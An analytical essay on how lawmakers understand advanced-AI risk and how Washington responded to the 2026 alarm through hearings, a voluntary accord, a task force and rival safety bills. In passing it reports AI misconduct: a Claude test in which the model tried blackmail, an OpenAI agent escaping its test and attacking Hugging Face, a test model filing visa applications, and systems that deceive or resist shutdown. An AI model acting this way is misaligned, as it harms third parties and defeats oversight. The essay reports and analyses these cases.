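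There are better reasons to expect AI to matter more in 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a December 2026 poll by the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Transformer's reporters also expect spending on AI in 2028 to far exceed that in the midterms. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the leading potential candidates have begun to take clearly different positions, so voters who care about AI may have a real choice. If only about 6% of voters still put AI among their top two issues by then, the lack of a choice between parties was probably not why so few did before.

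## How well do lawmakers and officials understand the risk?

Since so few people vote on AI, much depends on what politicians themselves think of the risk. Many seem to have become frightened in September 2026, when people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". But being frightened doesn't mean they understand the risk, and researchers have hardly measured how well they do.

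### Measuring elite attention

The most direct way to find out is to ask politicians, but few researchers have done so. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study also surveyed local officials, and its questions covered technologies such as self-driving cars.

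Pollsters reach congressional staff more often. Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, regularly asks senior aides which bills they expect to pass. In its April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI, compared with 48% for the Farm Bill. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) and an older edition, apparently from early 2024, included similar questions.

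| Survey | Measure | All staff who think it likely | Democratic staff | Republican staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (approximate) | AI regulation | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| November 2025 | Federal pre-emption of state AI rules | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| April 2026 | Federal AI framework | 11% | 5% | 18% |

These answers are weak evidence of what staff know. An aide may understand loss of control well and still expect no law because too few lawmakers would vote for one. The samples can also be small. The November 2025 survey reached 85 people, so even with random sampling, its 25% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

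Congressional aides seem to want AI regulation. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of aides surveyed, including 77% of those working for Republicans, looked to government first to regulate AI. In HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% preferred a mix of federal and state rules and 37% preferred federal rules alone. But the aides could have had anything from deepfakes to extinction in mind.

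Counting speeches and hearings is easier, and it allows comparisons over time. Across 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which is still only about 25 per country, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 102 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2025, up from the year before. Such counts measure how much legislators talk about AI, but they don't distinguish a speech warning about extinction from one praising AI for better crop forecasts.

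Comparable surveys or counts for the European Parliament alone are hard to find. Its members passed the AI Act, one of the first attempts to regulate AI across several countries, but a member could have voted for it out of concern about surveillance or discrimination without thinking about loss of control.

Public statements give more detail about individuals. In January 2026 a blogger used Anthropic's model Claude to look up what every member of Congress had said about AI, and an OpenAI model to score the results. The resulting post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found that roughly 20 members took artificial general intelligence seriously, while Claude found no substantial quotes from 151. Of the 21 members the post lists, seven were worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. They seem to expect AI to become very powerful, but they see the danger in a rival having it.

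The post acknowledges that its method is rough. It quotes Representative Eric Burlison as saying that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but someone who had never heard of AGI might say the same. Members who say nothing in public may also have private views.

### The House hearing on China, June 2025

At a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", the former Pentagon official Mark Beall told a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America was in two races. One was with China for economic and military advantage, and the other was to superintelligence. He said any country that won the second race without adequate safeguards could endanger everyone, including itself. Beall wanted America to keep competing with China while exploring a narrow agreement on superintelligence that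 each side could verify.

Several members of Congress understood the risk. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, who called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, explained correctly that programmers don't write out the rules a modern AI system follows, and asked about AI that does its own research. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better" after Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him.

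Other members confused the race against China with the problem of control. Representative Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This assumes the country would control what it had built, which Beall had questioned. Seth Moulton sensibly proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but described its purpose as limiting what America's adversaries might do.

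Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of a rogue AI army and played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, though the blogger thezvi says in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that it came from something else. Krishnamoorthi also wanted to ban Chinese models to keep Americans from sending them data. That concern applies to a Chinese company's online service, but people can also run open Chinese models on their own computers, and thezvi wonders whether Krishnamoorthi knew this.

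Krishnamoorthi also announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values", and said that nobody should release such a system until they know it is safe. As thezvi points out, nobody knows how to ensure this. A workable law would have to specify what evidence of safety is enough and who judges it. A rule about release could also come too late, because a system can do harm during testing. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

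Members left little time for questions about superintelligence. Tokuda asked about it only after two other questions, which left no time for an answer. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could explain what an agreement on superintelligence should contain. By thezvi's account, most of the hearing was about the need for democracies to beat authoritarian states.

### The House Oversight roundtable, April 2026

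On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met company executives and academics to discuss AI. Many members were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had recently limited access to because of its hacking ability. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a much wider-ranging discussion than the 2025 hearing. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. William Timmons asked about fake pornographic images of real people, and Yassamin Ansari about energy use and the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

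Crane was right to ask about the whole race, since that kind of danger could come from any company's product. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire" in ten years.

But the members' worries have little in common apart from AI, and some of the remedies conflict. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model with moral objections might prevent American forces from using lethal force. In a sense this is also a fear of losing control. The obvious remedy, a model that always obeys, would be easier to misuse.

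Crane's question seems to have received less discussion than it deserved. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was "going to kill us". He also wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. A well-prepared member might have asked how he could be so confident about systems that people understand so poorly, but the account on Min's website mentions no such question. Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

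### ControlAI's briefings

Lawmakers who come to meetings about AI are presumably more interested in it than those who don't. The best evidence about the rest comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024 it has briefed British parliamentarians in private and asked them to sign a statement. The statement cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 declaration on extinction risk, adds that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

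García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had briefed for ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assured the campaign that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez added that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to do so.

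About a third of the first group signed. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About 9% of all members of these bodies had signed. Of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

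In the United States, lgonza reports that ControlAI met with 18 members of Congress, and with staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. These figures count meetings, not signatures. Worldwide, the campaign had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has met over 135 lawmakers in Canada, and that over 40 publicly support a similar campaign.

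All these figures come from the campaign or its allies. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest. The 80–85% is García Martínez's impression, not a test result, and a campaigner who gives briefings has some reason to think that people need them. People who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't, so the figures don't show that nearly half of Parliament would sign.

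The signatures are public, but they are weak evidence of understanding. García Martínez says recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, partly because MPs saw colleagues they trusted getting involved. Some later signatories may therefore have relied on their colleagues' judgment instead of weighing the argument. ControlAI could measure how much parliamentarians learn from a briefing by asking them a few factual questions beforehand and again several months later.

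### Obstacles to understanding

Lawmakers have few people to explain AI to them. García Martínez notes that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents, and that some peers have none. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service gives members nonpartisan research. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the service told a House panel it could use $1.6 million to hire AI-focused staff and obtain a specialised model. Less than 3% of the bill summaries it had produced with AI met its standards.

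A late 2023 survey described in The Fulcrum found signs that Congress's access to nonpartisan expertise had improved since early 2022. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The Senate held three briefings for all senators and nine "Insight Forums" on AI in 2023 and 2024, and Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* points out that many of the advances they covered are now obsolete.

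AI companies are eager to supply policymakers with information. British ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, according to lgonza, who accepts that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. In Washington, income from AI-related lobbying reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *The AI Industry Boom* (2026) reports. Policymakers also learn from the companies' products. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier (Hawkins, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments.

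In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Ten of the witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another. She argues that senators repeated the companies' claims and dropped the qualifications. For example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

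Some of Leach's other evidence is less convincing. She cites an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia who said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker had used it two hearings earlier, so he can't have picked it up from that testimony.

The companies didn't hide the danger from senators either. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. The companies may have had more influence on which remedies senators considered realistic. IBM's witness recommended regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development because he didn't think it would happen. He was right, and he may have reached that view on his own, but a legislator who rules out a pause from the start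 has little reason to learn how one could work.

Other issues also compete for lawmakers' time. During the April roundtable, other members of Congress were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Even within AI policy, China can take up most of the attention. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on his colleagues' poor grasp of AI: "if they can't comprehend it, they can't comprehend the threats". He was referring to China's army getting American chips, a threat that lawmakers could understand well without knowing anything about loss of control.

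### Repeating a warning and judging a bill

A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "what can I do about it?" A lawmaker can repeat that AI might cause extinction without knowing enough to judge a bill, which requires knowing which systems it covers, who would test them, and what would happen if the systems failed.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models. If so, a dangerous system might well be running in another country, where a British minister couldn't switch it off. Someone who knew only that experts fear extinction would probably miss this weakness in the amendment.

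ControlAI also wrote a bill against superintelligence, which Sobel introduced. A lawmaker who relies on one campaign for both the warning and the wording of the law is as dependent as one who relies on a company's lobbyists. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach.

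Lawmakers pass laws about medicines without knowing much pharmacology because they can question regulators and independent scientists. They don't have to become engineers to deal with AI either. A reasonable standard is that they know what to ask and can get answers from someone without a stake in the outcome. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators knew what to ask. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their request that Senate committees define AGI better and establish how likely it is and how large the risks would be.

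Some lawmakers are now asking about specific events. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Britain's AI minister about how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the same incident, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Answers to such questions can help people write a better law, though Hawley depended on the company to supply them. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that when Congress returned from recess that month, there was little agreement on whether or how to intervene. Alarm alone might persuade members to intervene, but they would need the kind of detail Hawley requested to decide how.

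## What did the alarm of autumn 2026 produce in Washington?

In the three months after people at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity, Washington produced a voluntary accord with six companies, a White House task force and three serious bills. As of 5 December 2026, no federal law required any company to test a model or hold one back. The episode is a useful test of whether attention leads to policy, because the alarm rose suddenly, on known dates, and some lawmakers already had proposals ready.

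Two well-known theories describe what tends to happen next. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. A disaster can draw attention to a problem that nobody knows how to solve, while specialists may spend years on a solution before anyone wants it. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and see political advantage in acting. Windows close quickly, so on Kingdon's account Congress would have to act on a nearly finished proposal or wait for another chance.

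The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In 1972 he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, they lose interest, and for a long time afterwards the issue gets only occasional attention. But Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually outlast it.

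### What was already under way

The debate in Washington began to change before the September warnings, so they don't account for everything that followed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking ability. The tone changed most noticeably among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security.

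In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most capable models for a voluntary 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, introduced a draft of the Great American AI Act the same week. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced models, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because its sweeping pre-emption would override state laws on AI.

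AI agents acted outside their instructions in several incidents over the summer. In the best known, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July and attacked the company Hugging Face. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the six, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said in a statement published by Rep. Trahan's office that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She wanted companies to disclose such incidents.

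The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Some supporters of regulation also criticized it. The advocacy group ARI objected that the bill would permanently override state laws and would let developers judge whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the harms. Under the bill, the government could halt a release, but only after the developer had made that judgment.

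In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill written in response, which would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves.

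On 4 August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues complained to the administration that its oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). When the alarm came in autumn, Washington already had a voluntary review system, a bipartisan bill and a dispute about state laws.

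### Three weeks in the Senate

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other Anthropic staff publicly gave their odds of human extinction that week. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warnings had jolted some lawmakers before they returned to Washington from recess.

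Gold's sources thought only one bill had a chance before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was drafting it with Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. They hadn't published the text, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff their comments, and the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. OpenAI's Chris Lehane used Kingdon's term when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now," and urged Congress to prefer meaningful action to a perfect policy.

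The draft centered on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks also covered a power to block dangerous models and the pre-emption of state laws.

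A duty of care doesn't require Congress to predict which precautions will matter in five years. Its weakness is that it requires "reasonable" precautions, which are hard to define for advanced AI. For a bridge or a medicine, officials can compare a company's precautions with established practice. Nobody has an established method for keeping a highly capable AI system under control, so a developer could follow the industry's best practice and still be taking an enormous risk.

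The sponsors also described the bill differently. Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz wrote that it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz's description covers misuse but doesn't obviously cover loss of control, which had frightened people that month.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the talks had run into disputes over how far to go, and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had concerns. Progressives outside the talks wanted to go much further. Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In the House, Ro Khanna called for the certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

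On 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the window before the November midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He thought this was the only idea with a chance in the near term. He said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the next Congress.

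*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement and that his committee couldn't take up a bill until after the election. The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz blocked the request, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner expected Congress not to return until after the midterms.

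It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most. The senators did disagree about scope, but senators often settle such disagreements when they have time, and these had about three weeks. Cruz was also negotiating for a party whose president opposed limits on AI, and he may have wanted a narrow law or been content with none.

Kingdon's account fits these weeks fairly well. Lawmakers recognised a problem, but the Senate's proposal wasn't finished and the politics were unfavourable. However, the account would have fitted success just as well, since one could then have said that all three conditions were met. The FRONTIER Act also counts against a simple reading of the account. It was already written in September and had sponsors from both parties, but it didn't advance either, so having a bill ready was evidently not enough.

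### The accord of 29 September

While Warner's bill was failing, Trump was meeting AI executives at the White House. He signed a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI had become part of SpaceX. The accord's four steps include introducing "robust internal controls", working with an independent external auditor and setting up a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

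Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, however, the accord can't be enforced in court. Some of its steps were things the companies already did or had promised to do. A line in the accord suggests that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations.

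This outcome probably fits Kingdon's view that people often start with a favourite solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. Voluntary review had been the administration's policy since June, and the companies had been making voluntary safety promises since at least 2023. The accord required no vote or new money, and nobody had to change their mind about regulation, so it could be ready three weeks after the alarm began.

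### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Trump insists on saying "super intelligence" where other people say "artificial intelligence", so the task force deals with AI in general, not only with systems that far exceed human ability.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The members also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these puts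 something close to loss of control on an official list of risks. According to a White House account, the members didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. If it works, officials will learn about incidents like July's directly from developers instead of from the news. But the task force has no rule requiring companies to report incidents, and companies most want to hide those that officials most need to know about.

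On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's promises, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

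These dates are easy to meet because the commitments don't set a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor won't report until 2028. None of the commitments requires a company to delay a model if the auditor finds it dangerous. The dates are still an improvement on the September text, which had none, and outsiders will be able to check in January whether the companies have hired auditors.

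### The argument over self-policing

Trump's case for voluntary steps rested mainly on growth and competition. Investment in data centres had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He saw AI as a race with China in which only first place counted. He also thought the companies understood that they had to police themselves. OpenAI had provided some evidence of this the day before the accord, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

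Speed is a better argument for the accord, though Trump didn't emphasise it. Six companies agreed to outside audits within three weeks of the warnings, while the Senate couldn't agree on a draft. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise as the technology changes. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in making models safer.

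His colleague Robin Jia was more sceptical about relying on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Amodei, who signed the accord, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

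I think the critics correctly identify the main weakness as competition rather than bad faith. A company that delays a model because of a worrying audit may lose customers to a company that doesn't, and the accord gives neither a reason to expect the other to wait. It also covers only its signatories, and Rugaber and colleagues don't list Microsoft or Amazon among them.

The companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The federal government buys AI, controls exports of chips and can investigate almost any large business, so an executive has good reasons to keep a promise made to the president in person. Hashim and colleagues think that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Informal power can restrain a company, but it can also be arbitrary, as Gillibrand and her colleagues had complained. A developer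 can't easily appeal against an unwritten standard, and a president can drop it whenever he likes.

On 3 December the Justice Department added some pressure of its own with guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). The guidance creates no new offences, but when prosecutors investigate a company under existing law, its efforts to prevent wrongdoing can affect whether they charge it and what penalty they seek. A company that had promised an audit and never arranged one might find those efforts harder to defend.

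The American laws written specifically to bind developers of the most capable models are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those enacted by California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York passed theirs before the alarm of autumn 2026, so the alarm did not cause them. It may have helped to protect them, because federal pre-emption became less popular in Congress over the same months.

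### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Lawmakers and companies kept drafting legislation after the Senate talks stalled. In October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies".

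Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He also feared that passing a weak law would close the policy window and forestall a stronger one. The thresholds do look high. The agent that attacked Hugging Face would probably have fallen well short of them, and officials might struggle to prove that a similar model threatened anything worse until it had done it. (Amodei set out his own principles for legislation the next month, in an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).)

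The bills proposed by early December were much stricter. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft around the start of December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, quotes her replying fairly directly to Trump's talk of self-policing: "No industry gets to police itself". Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third bill is a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the original.

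All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They differ considerably in other respects.

| Bill | Who tests models | Who can block a release | Can it limit the pace of development? |
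|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Yes, CAISI could set limits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each model before release | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government | Not directly |

Private testers may find it easier to hire specialists at short notice, but they could lose business if they get a reputation for failing models. Government evaluators don't depend on AI companies for their income, but CAISI would have to recruit people whom those companies can pay far more. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

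The SAFE AI Act would also require the earliest testing. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before its public release. This matters because a company may use a new model in its own research months before selling it. But the July agent escaped during a test, and requiring more tests doesn't by itself make them secure.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission to release an advanced model, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. A model of uncertain safety would stay off the market until someone resolved the doubt, whereas it would reach the market if a regulator had to prove it was dangerous before blocking it. A slow regulator could also hold up harmless models under the approval requirement. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

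Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, limit "inputs", which would presumably include computing power, and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors and progress might become too fast for people to check. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation.

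But the bill would not require anyone to use these powers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, and a president who has promised never to stifle AI could leave the powers unused. Outside testers might then publish alarming results about a model while the commerce secretary declined to block it. Supporters of the bill could reduce this danger by writing some numerical limits into the law, though Congress would find it hard to choose sensible ones and harder to update them.

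The SAFE AI Act's timetable is another problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the act became law on January 1, 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, about six months before the next president took office. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but 18 months is a very long time in an industry that released several generations of models in 2026.

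### Attention after the midterms

The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills appeared more than two months after reporters had declared the window nearly shut, and they were stronger than the proposals that had failed in September. This is consistent with Kingdon's account, in which specialists keep improving their proposals between windows. It also suggests that September's alarm affected what lawmakers were willing to propose more than what they could pass. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that vague statements about doing something had turned into concrete bill text.

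Downs's cycle fits less well so far. He expected alarm to leave institutions behind, and the alarm of 2026 did produce the Super Intelligence Force, though a task force with a 120-day assignment could easily disappear. Trump's argument about growth and China resembles the stage at which people discover what a solution would require them to give up. But by early December there was little sign of the loss of interest that should follow. It may still come, since Downs was describing changes that can take years.

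He also thought the cycle applied to problems that most people don't experience directly, that arise from something beneficial to a powerful group, and that stop being exciting. Advanced AI risk meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because new incidents keep occurring. The visa applications came to light in October, and in the first week of December the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to encryption after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Such events could renew the alarm each time, or people could get used to them.

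Attention to AI can also shift to issues other than the risk of losing control of it. The week Schiff introduced his bill, lawmakers of both parties questioned Huang in a series of angry hearings about Nvidia chips reaching China, and they were already planning more hearings.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the bills through committee. But Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December. The revised FRONTIER Act had none, although Trahan said she was still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with her. The easiest law to pass might be one that makes the accord's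 audits compulsory, because Trump has already signed a document saying that this could one day make sense.

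## How large is the community working on AI safety, and who is in it?

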